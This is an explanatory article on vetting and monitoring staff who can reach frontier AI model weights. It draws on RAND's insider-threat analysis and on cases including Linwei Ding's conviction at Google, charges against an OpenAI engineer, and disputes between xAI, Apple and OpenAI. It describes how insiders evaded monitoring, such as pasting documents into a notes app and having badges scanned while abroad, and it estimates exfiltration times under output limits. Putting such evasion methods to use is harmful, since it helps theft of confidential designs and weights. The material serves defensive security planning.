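# Vetting staff who can reach frontier AI model weights, and passing their records between employers

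## What vetting is and why access to model weights calls for it

Vetting is the process by which an employer collects information about a person to decide whether to trust them with access to something valuable. The employer may review the decision later. Governments vet the people who handle state secrets, and nuclear plants and airlines vet many of their staff. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, face the same task because some of their staff can reach the model weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement.

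### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights cost a great deal to produce but little to use, which makes a copy worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

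Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copy or disable it. Unlike a leaked password, which a company can change, the copied weights keep working on any suitable machine. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that the new holder can retrain the model to remove its safety measures, or use it for their own AI research.

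It is hard to say how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. These findings are consistent if leaks are counted separately from thefts. Neither is much evidence about thefts that victims missed or kept quiet, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

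Weight access here means the ability to read, copy or change the weights, or to administer the systems that hold them. Many kinds of staff have it. Researchers who adjust a trained model or study its inner workings often use software that gives them the full weights. Infrastructure engineers manage the storage and keep the servers running. Security staff may never open the weights, but they can change the code and settings that protect them, and RAND treated such changes as no less sensitive than direct access. Contractors and suppliers can have access too. RAND cited a press report that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme involved setting up several front companies to get a single mechanic with a USB stick into the plant.

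### Three kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who could use it, knowingly or not, to do harm. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) lists several ways insiders differ, including whether they mean to do harm and whether they became inclined to do it before or after they joined. (Martin once headed the British government body that advises on protective security.) For vetting, these differences give three kinds of insider.

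An infiltrator takes a job already intending to misuse their access. A capable state can train someone for years before they apply anywhere, without knowing in advance which employer it will target. RAND noted that many employers filter candidates by similar criteria, so one well-prepared agent would suit many of them. Its examples include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for Moscow.

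Most known insiders joined in good faith and turned later, according to Martin and Mercer. They also remark that the best insiders may never be found, and a trained infiltrator is presumably harder to find than an angry engineer, so the known cases may undercount infiltrators. An employee may turn for money, as the FBI agent and Russian spy Robert Hanssen claimed he did, or because of a grievance or a cause. Recruiters can also hide who they are. As RAND describes it, a foreign service can find an employee who wants AI progress to slow down and propose a scheme that supposedly slows it, and the employee may do great damage while believing it is right.

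The last kind of insider is careless or coerced. A breach at the password company LastPass began with outdated media software on an employee's own computer. In one form of coercion that RAND describes, an adversary persuades someone to copy a single file that looks unimportant, then reveals that copying it was a serious offence and threatens to expose them unless they continue.

### The steps of vetting

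Employers differ in how many steps they take and how thoroughly they check. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, an official guide, describes the US government's process. Before there is a candidate, the agency rates how much harm someone in the post could do, and that rating determines how thorough the check will be. A candidate with a conditional offer then gives fingerprints and fills in a questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign travel and close associates, and investigators verify the answers. A private company usually runs some of the same checks but has fewer powers.

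**Proof of identity** comes first, because every later check depends on searching under the right name. The employer compares documents with the person and with official records. This catches an infiltrator who uses a false identity if the forgery is poor enough, but not one who applies under their real name, as Philby did.

**Education and employment checks** involve asking universities and past employers to confirm what the applicant wrote. Martin and Mercer say the purpose is to test whether the application is honest. An invented degree or a hidden job is a reason to investigate further. An accurate history is only weak evidence of loyalty, and a state that trains its agents will give them real degrees.

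**Criminal and court records** show what reached the police or a judge in the places where the employer can search. They miss misconduct that a former employer settled privately, and most of what an intelligence service might hold about an applicant's contacts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

**Credit checks** can reveal debts that could make an employee easier to bribe or coerce. They are crude predictors, because many people in debt never betray anyone and someone who acts for a cause may have excellent credit.

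**References** can show how a person behaved at work when rules were inconvenient, which no register records. They might reveal earlier carelessness, for example. But applicants tend to choose referees who like them, and many former employers will give only a neutral reference, which confirms job title and dates.

**The interview** lets the applicant explain gaps and contradictions in the file. Government investigators may also interview people who know the applicant well, and some intelligence and law enforcement posts add psychological, medical or polygraph examinations. There is little scientific support for judging character this way. Martin and Mercer report evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but a slight difference between groups is too small to identify the one dangerous person on a research team.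 They say practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs of emerging risk.

**Adjudication** is the step in which someone weighs the findings against stated criteria. The US government assigns it to a trained adjudicator who took no part in the investigation and who considers the person's behaviour as a whole. This separation guards against an investigator who has become attached to a theory. It adds no facts to the findings, though, and an adjudicator can still refuse an honest applicant because of past problems or approve an infiltrator whose record is clean.

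**Monitoring** starts once the person has access. It includes confidential channels through which colleagues can raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on company systems, and, in US government work, continuous vetting, a service that routinely checks for new information about people already approved. Monitoring is the step that most directly addresses employees who turn against their employer after being hired. It can also catch carelessness, because an unusual data transfer can be spotted whatever the person intended. RAND cited a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases involving convicted employees who had taken data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to ask colleagues to speak up, although about 60 percent of cases had no such warning on record.

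In **the exit process**, the employer shuts the leaver's accounts, collects their devices, checks what they recently copied and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. These steps are only as reliable as the employer's list of what the person could open, and staff who change roles often keep the access that came with the old one, which security specialists call privilege creep. The employer also cannot take back what the leaver remembers. An engineer could leave with a model's architecture in memory, as RAND observed, but could not memorise terabytes of weights, so stealing weights requires making a copy, which can leave traces.

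Checks before hiring do little to stop an honest person from clicking on the wrong link. RAND recommended countering carelessness with training, fake phishing messages sent by the company's own security team, and policies that software enforces so that nobody has to remember them.

### After the hiring check, and after the job

This sequence leaves two gaps. The first is that most checking happens before the first day of work, while most known insiders turned against their employers after they were hired. A clean file records how things stood on the date of the search, but debt, a quarrel with a manager or a friendly approach from a stranger at a conference may come years later. In 2024, RAND proposed a background check on every employee, plus extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems.

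The other gap is in the information passed between employers. A company learns far more about people while they work there than it could before hiring them, such as who ignored security warnings, who asked for files outside their project, and who resigned during an inquiry. Unless someone prosecutes or sues, none of this reaches a public record. If the company gives a neutral reference, the next employer has to start again by checking diplomas and court records.

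US government agencies have a partial remedy. Someone who already holds a trust decision at the same or a higher level does not have to repeat the forms, and the government is cutting its investigation tiers from five to three, partly so that vetted workers can move between agencies more easily. The problem may be worse in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of private companies control the critical capabilities. A researcher who leaves one of them under suspicion can therefore find similar work at only a few others, each of which has its own weights to protect.

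### Limiting access as well as judging people

Delaney and colleagues divide the insider threat into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting is an attempt to judge motive. Limits on access reduce opportunity, even when the judgement about a person was wrong. Governments treat vetting and access as separate decisions. After an adjudicator finds a person eligible to see classified information, that person still sees none of it until the agency decides that the job requires it.

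RAND built much of its 2024 advice on this distinction. It described five levels of security, and the third was the first designed to withstand insiders. At that level, it proposed that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel with restricted output, no more than 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. For the restricted channel, it suggested a limit of one gigabyte of output per researcher per month. A rogue researcher who used the full limit to copy a one-terabyte model would need more than eighty years. RAND warned that compressed or partial copies might be useful too, and advised planners to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one person would still need over eight years, but a hundred people acting together would need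 about a month, so the number of people with access matters as well as the output limit.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified, since it would slow research. RAND thought better-designed interfaces could resolve much of this conflict, because people can do useful work on a model without being able to read its weights.

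In the press release for the report, RAND (2024) listed seven measures that AI companies should adopt first, including authorising fewer people to access weights and setting up insider threat programmes. It said that all seven were feasible within a year but that none had been widely implemented. Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues asked companies to report their vetting processes and the number of people at each level of access, and acknowledged that their requests on insider threats went beyond current industry practice. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, list stronger background checks among the priorities for joint work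 by companies and governments, though not among the ten areas that participants rated most important.

Access limits depend on the people who run them. Martin and Mercer warn that access controls are never watertight and that insiders typically acquire more access than their role allows. RAND's remedy was to require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, to approve a full copy of the weights. This makes it harder for an insider to act alone but still relies on the approvers. The limits constrain the administrators who set them and the twenty or so people able to make copies least, so a mistake in vetting these people does the most harm.

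## Google and OpenAI: two prosecutions of engineers already on staff

In two American criminal cases, employees came under suspicion long after their hiring checks. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over an audio recorder hidden in a conference room. The charges against him are unproven. Neither case is known to involve the theft of frontier model weights.

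### Linwei Ding's copying at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before joining Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a revised list of charges, gives the fullest account of what came next. It sets out the prosecution's claims, and although the jury later convicted him of the thefts, the verdict does not confirm every detail.

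At Google, Ding wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI work efficiently in the company's data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential designs. His contract forbade outside work directly related to Google's business. He started in May 2019, made his first known upload on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said that using Notes helped him avoid immediate detection.

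The government's count of the files he took grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the revised indictment at more than 1,000. By the trial, it was 1,255 documents totaling roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. Prosecutors never charged him with taking a model's weights.

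Meanwhile, Ding took on two roles in China without telling Google. In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young AI company, emailed him about an offer to become chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and met investors for Rongshu there. By 30 May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing that November. A few days later, he circulated a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

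In the indictment, the first upload comes 23 days before the first emails from Rongshu. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) instead puts the job offer before the theft, and dates the first copying to 2021. Rongshu's emails referred to an offer already made, so the two sides may have talked earlier, and the order of events does not show what prompted the theft.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. On 8 December, he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads or the two companies. On 14 December, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December.

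Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had spoken at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. According to the indictment, the company only then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which showed the year of uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and a grand jury indicted him in March.

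### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

On 29 January 2026, the jury took three hours to find Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The espionage convictions did not last. The charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Judge Vince Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had shown this. At a hearing in June, he said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April 2023 from his actions that September or October.

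On 29 June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding outright or order a new trial, but left the espionage question open, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. On 20 August, he threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

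On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months. *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, from NDTV Profit, reported that the judge thought that range too low for the seriousness of the conduct. Ding must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Mint gives as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. They may be right, but that is because of his conviction and the heavy publicity, which most departing employees under suspicion never face.

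Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### Which checks could have caught Ding

The first two columns of this timeline come from the court papers and press reports, and the third is inference. A "later records check" means a new search of public records and the web after someone has been hired.

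| Date | Signal | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2019 | No known warning sign | A hiring check had nothing known to find |
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploads over 1,000 files to a personal account | Workplace monitoring |
| June 2022 | Rongshu's chief executive emails him about a senior post | Duty to report outside work, if it covers offers |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He spends almost five months in China | Workplace monitoring of login locations |
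| December 2022 to April 2023 | He meets investors, and Rongshu presents him as an executive | Duty to report outside work |
| By 30 May 2023 | He founds Zhisuan | Duty to report outside work; later records check, if it covers Chinese company registers |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan in Beijing | Duty to report outside work; later records check, if it covers Chinese websites |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China | Workplace monitoring, which did catch it |
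| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge | Workplace monitoring that compares badge and login locations |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight | None of the four |

A more thorough hiring check would probably have changed nothing, since Ding worked at Google for three years before the first known upload. Google would have had more to find in a later records check. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology. But the earliest date the indictment gives for Zhisuan is 30 May 2023, four weeks after the main uploads had ended. Finding the company then could have led Google to the stolen files seven months sooner, but could not have prevented the theft.

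Google's contract terms already barred competing work, and Ding broke them without telling the company. With a duty to report, an employer mainly learns about honest staff and needs independent checks to learn about the others. The duty still gives the employer grounds to act on a hidden directorship without first proving theft.

Monitoring had the best chance of catching Ding, and Google already held much of the evidence. Its system could raise an alert when someone's badge and network login were in different places, but prosecutors did not state whether the December badge scans triggered one. They described a three-week gap between the interview on 8 December and the search of Ding's network history. During that gap, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The Justice Department dated the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it came after he signed the statement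 that he had deleted everything. A rule that any suspicious upload leads to an immediate search of the person's full history would probably have exposed him that week.

Ding's case is a better guide to protecting designs and code than to protecting weights. The fourteen thousand pages he copied over a year come to about 1,200 a month, which would probably fit within the one-gigabyte monthly limit that RAND proposed for researchers. A terabyte of weights would exceed that limit, and nobody could paste it into a notes application.

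### The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October 2026, according to Pandey (2026) in *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*. The Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October. Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* that his LinkedIn profile lists OpenAI from 2025 and Meta before that.

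Prosecutors allege that he researched how to build a recorder and where in the company to put it, and in late September hid a customised one behind a television in an executive conference room. According to The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026), the device was in a USB port at the back of the television, covered with toilet paper. Mint reported that searches of his home and devices allegedly found similar components, and photographs that appeared to show reconnaissance of other areas, including a second room for sensitive meetings.

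According to a Reuters article carried by NDTV, a court filing further alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The article also described regular contact between him and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the country.

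His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. The lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a federal recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The recorder and the contact with the royal are therefore separate allegations, and any link between them is inference. OpenAI dismissed him after the arrest and said it had no indication of customer data theft.

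| Date | Alleged signal | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | He joins OpenAI, with no reported warning sign | A hiring check had nothing reported to find |
| Not reported | A Saudi royal tries to recruit him | Duty to report outside work, if it covers offers and foreign contacts |
| Not reported | He searches for executives' Saudi travel and meetings | Workplace monitoring |
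| Not reported | He researches how to build and place a recorder | Workplace monitoring, if he used company systems |
| Not reported | He photographs other areas of the office | Workplace monitoring by cameras or colleagues |
| Late September 2026 | He hides the recorder | Workplace monitoring by cameras or room searches |

The alleged conduct would not normally appear in a court register or credit file, so a later records check would probably have missed it. Workplace monitoring could have caught more, but most of these signals are ambiguous on their own. An engineer may have an innocent reason to look up an executive's trip, and AI engineers receive many job offers. A duty to report every offer would overwhelm the security team with reports. A duty limited to offers from foreign governments and ruling families would be easier to run, and would have covered the contact described in the filing.

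### Access to information inside OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices described long-standing worries about how widely information circulated there. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

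Some of these worries predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff took them to senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

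OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository holds only part of its code and no model weights. It also said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people had said it previously did not do. One person said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

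Both accounts could be true, because weights can be strictly controlled while design documents and executives' travel plans remain easy to find. An outsider cannot check either account. If the five people are right, vetting only the staff with weight access would leave out many who could learn how the models work. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers in Axios in 2024 to list the proprietary data in their systems and who has access to it.

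### Espionage training and the number of undetected cases

AI companies also train staff to recognise spies. The *Wall Street Journal* described an OpenAI training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and starts asking about work. OpenAI's trainers also warn about offers of money and seduction. They tell staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

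Such training can help a loyal employee notice and report an approach, but it does much less to stop someone who has already decided to take files. The *Journal* article also mentioned officials' concerns about Chinese nationals at AI companies and lawsuits over staff who changed employers.

Nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unnoticed. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the *Journal* that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," but that is a guess. Two detected cases, one of them unproven, are not enough to estimate a rate. That would require knowing how many employees had comparable access and how many thefts their employers missed. Google overlooked a year of uploads and found them only after Ding had uploaded more files and promoted his company at a conference. If he had stopped in May 2023 and kept quiet, Google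 might never have searched his history.

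## What the next employer learns when staff move between AI companies

Prosecutors published their accusations against Ding and Alfozan, so any employer who searches for either name will find them. Most people who leave an AI company under suspicion never face charges, and their next employer depends on what the old one chooses to disclose. Moves between rivals are common in AI, and the *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint described them as another route for leaks. In a few cases, the old employer has gone to court, so outsiders can see what it claims to have known about the leaver and when.

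### xAI's claims about Xuechen Li and other leavers

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, accusing him of taking confidential data about its chatbot, Grok, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI (NDTV, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*). In September, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for jobs there (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

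xAI's case against OpenAI failed twice. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version because xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the order). Two of the eight allegedly took source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. xAI did not claim that the recruiter told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Lin later refused xAI's request for six months to investigate, saying it should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

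xAI's second attempt concentrated on Li. On 15 June, Lin dismissed it for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. Konduparty (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets and that Li had never worked there. Four months later, the *Journal* still described him as an engineer who went to OpenAI, so an employer relying on press coverage could get even his job history wrong. The rulings dealt with OpenAI's conduct and did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

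xAI says Li took the data after accepting OpenAI's offer, so a reference given before the offer would have contained no warning, however frank xAI had been. Once xAI knew, it could have alerted OpenAI by writing to it directly or by suing. It sued, and Li never started the job, though it is unclear whether the suit was the reason. A late reference check might have caught the two employees who were still talking to a recruiter, but only if xAI had already noticed the copying.

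The rulings may also discourage a new employer from asking about a recruit's last weeks in the old job. In comments on the February order on the website of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, litigator Sarah Tishler explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that suspicious timing and even downloaded files were not enough. Since liability depends partly on what the new employer knew, a cautious company might prefer to know little about that period.

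*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick, suggests a different precaution, which is to have recruits from competitors certify that they hold none of their former employer's confidential information. An honest recruit who has forgotten about files on a home computer will probably look for them before signing, but a dishonest one can sign anyway, much as Ding signed his statement for Google.

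### Apple's dispute with OpenAI

The dispute between Apple and OpenAI is about consumer devices and includes no claim about model weights, but each company is the old employer in one part of it and the new employer in another. Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026. One of them, Chang Liu, was an engineer at Apple for eight years and joined OpenAI in January. The other, Tang Tan, is OpenAI's head of hardware.

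Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, stayed in touch with an Apple employee who went on sharing internal information, and used a software bug to reach Apple's file servers. Apple says he downloaded hardware designs, manufacturing details and testing procedures while already working at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). It also claims that OpenAI asked candidates who still worked for Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*), and that people who had already moved to OpenAI advised others on what to take and how to get past Apple's security (Infobae, *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación*, 2026).

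OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says that Apple employees asked Liu to help them find material for their own work, that Apple's poor account management left former staff with access, and that Tan told his team not to use other companies' confidential information (Freedom Bunker, *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back*, 2026). Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them (Reuters, *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

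The court has not yet decided who is right. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview guides for candidates from Apple, technical presentations that might mention Apple's technology, and copies of data from devices it had already collected. He refused early access to OpenAI's hardware research. According to TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026), he moved quickly because he saw a real danger that someone would destroy evidence.

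The next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using the disputed information. OpenAI then agreed not to use it while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The agreement was voluntary, though the judge can enforce it. Apple has since described it as an order to stop. The trial should begin on 19 July 2027, and neither company has proved its claims of theft, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), a bdnews24 explainer.

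If Apple's account is right, it could have known from the start that Liu had not returned his laptop, but it seems to have learned the rest much later. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple found the bug while investigating messages between Liu and Yu-Ting Peng, the employee he had stayed in touch with. Peng has since moved to OpenAI too. Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file containing trade secrets in March, four months before Apple sued. Apple alleges that OpenAI's managers were involved, in which case they would already have known. If they were not, they could have learned of the problem from a letter from Apple, from Liu or Peng, or from checks on their own systems.

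OpenAI's counterclaims, filed on 27 November, concern an engineer who went the other way, from OpenAI back to Apple, and whom OpenAI calls only Employee X. According to Soha's *OpenAI kiện ngược Apple, tố ép nhà cung cấp*, the engineer joined OpenAI on 2 December 2025, left on 2 June 2026 and returned to Apple. OpenAI says the engineer first sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, including a 76-page procedure for taking measurements at suppliers, and in July briefed senior Apple managers on OpenAI's unreleased products. On 9 October, about three months after the alleged briefing, OpenAI wrote to Apple demanding that this stop.

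Apple responded to a direct warning about one of its staff by saying that it has policies against using former employers' information and had found no evidence to support the claims. Apple may be right, but it was judging an accusation against itself, so a third company would have no independent finding to consult. That company would probably never hear of the accusation, since OpenAI's filing does not name the engineer.

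### What a lawsuit leaves out

OpenAI says that about 400 people have joined it from Apple, and that Apple has sued two of them and sent warning letters to about 40 others. If these figures are right, a court search on one of the 400 would most likely find nothing. That could mean Apple had no concerns about the person, missed something, or decided that a claim was not worth the cost. TuttoTech reported that Apple had identified eleven other former employees as possible witnesses or participants, a description that covers bystanders as well as suspects.

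Even an accurate statement that someone left with company files may mean little. OpenAI claims that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and to send work messages from personal ones, then treats the leftover data as theft when they resign. If so, almost any leaver could face the same accusation, and the next employer could not use it to judge who is dangerous. Apple replies that its case concerns deliberate theft, not files kept by accident. A useful record would need details that separate the two, such as the date of each transfer and whether the person tried to hide it.

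Lawsuits are also slow, and they cover only some kinds of misconduct. Apple filed its complaint six months after Liu left. Companies sue to protect secrets that have commercial value to a rival, so they have little reason to sue an engineer who shared passwords or ignored access rules but took nothing to a competitor. A company about to give that engineer access to model weights would still want to know. A complaint gives only one side's version, and it stays in the court file even after a judge dismisses the case.

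### Barret Zoph's disputed departure from Thinking Machines

In January 2026, by contrast, the new employer learned of an accusation within days at most. Barret Zoph, who had previously worked at OpenAI, had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up run by Mira Murati. Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a person with knowledge of the matter who spoke to The Information. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in a memo that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. Fortune (2026) and The Information both reported the memo.

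Zoph rejects the accusation. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks Newswav repeated, that the company fired him only after learning he was leaving. He said it had never told him the reason was misconduct or poor performance, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". No public evidence establishes which account is right.

OpenAI knew of the accusation against Zoph, disagreed with it and hired him. It had employed him before, so it could draw on its own experience of him. Another company would have had only two contradictory statements, one from the firm losing a co-founder and one from the firm hiring him. Quick disclosure would not have helped such a company much without evidence and Zoph's reply.

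### An invented example: the engineer who copied weights

None of these disputes involves a known copy of frontier model weights, so the following case is hypothetical. An engineer at Company A has legitimate access to the weights of its best model. To finish an experiment over a weekend, the engineer copies them to a rented server that the company has not approved. Company A's monitoring raises an alert nine days later. The engineer admits copying the weights, says it was only for convenience and deletes the files. Investigators find no sign that anyone else obtained them, but cannot rule it out because the server's logs are incomplete.

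Company A dismisses the engineer. It does not call the police or sue, partly because customers and thieves would learn from a lawsuit that its weights had left its secure systems. They sign an agreement under which the engineer returns all devices and promises confidentiality, and Company A promises to confirm only the engineer's job title and dates of employment. Three months later, the engineer applies to Company B for a job with weight access.

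On **the application form**, Company B asks why the engineer left. The engineer writes "to look for a new research role", which is evasive but not plainly false, since the engineer is looking for one. A more specific question, such as "Has an employer ever disciplined or dismissed you for breaking a rule about data or security?", would be harder to evade because the engineer would have to admit it or lie. Company B could later dismiss the engineer for lying, but only if it found out. An engineer who admits a foolish shortcut may also lose the job to someone who has done worse and denies it.

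A neutral reference confirms only the applicant's job title and dates of employment. Company A sends the same kind of reference for everyone, so it gives Company B no evidence about whether this applicant has breached security. If 5 in every 1,000 people who leave Company A have committed a serious breach, Company B should put the chance that this applicant is one of them at 0.5 percent both before and after it receives the reference.

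Company B could learn more by asking whether Company A would rehire the engineer. If Company A answers truthfully, it will say no. Suppose it would also refuse to rehire 45 others in every 1,000, for reasons such as poor work or bad behaviour. Of the 50 people who get a "no", 5 have committed a serious breach, so a "no" raises the chance of a serious breach from 0.5 to 10 percent. Company B then has good reason to investigate, but not to reject the engineer outright, because nine in ten people with the same answer got it for other reasons.

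**The court search** finds nothing, because nobody charged or sued the engineer. If Company A had sued, as xAI sued Li, Company B would have found the complaint and could have asked about it.

**The commercial report** comes from a background-check firm, which confirms the engineer's identity and degree, searches court records again and verifies past jobs. To verify the job at Company A, the firm contacts its personnel office or checks a payroll database that Company A supplies, and either way it gets the same title and dates. Company B now has four results that look satisfactory, though none comes from the people who know what happened, and it gives the engineer access to its weights.

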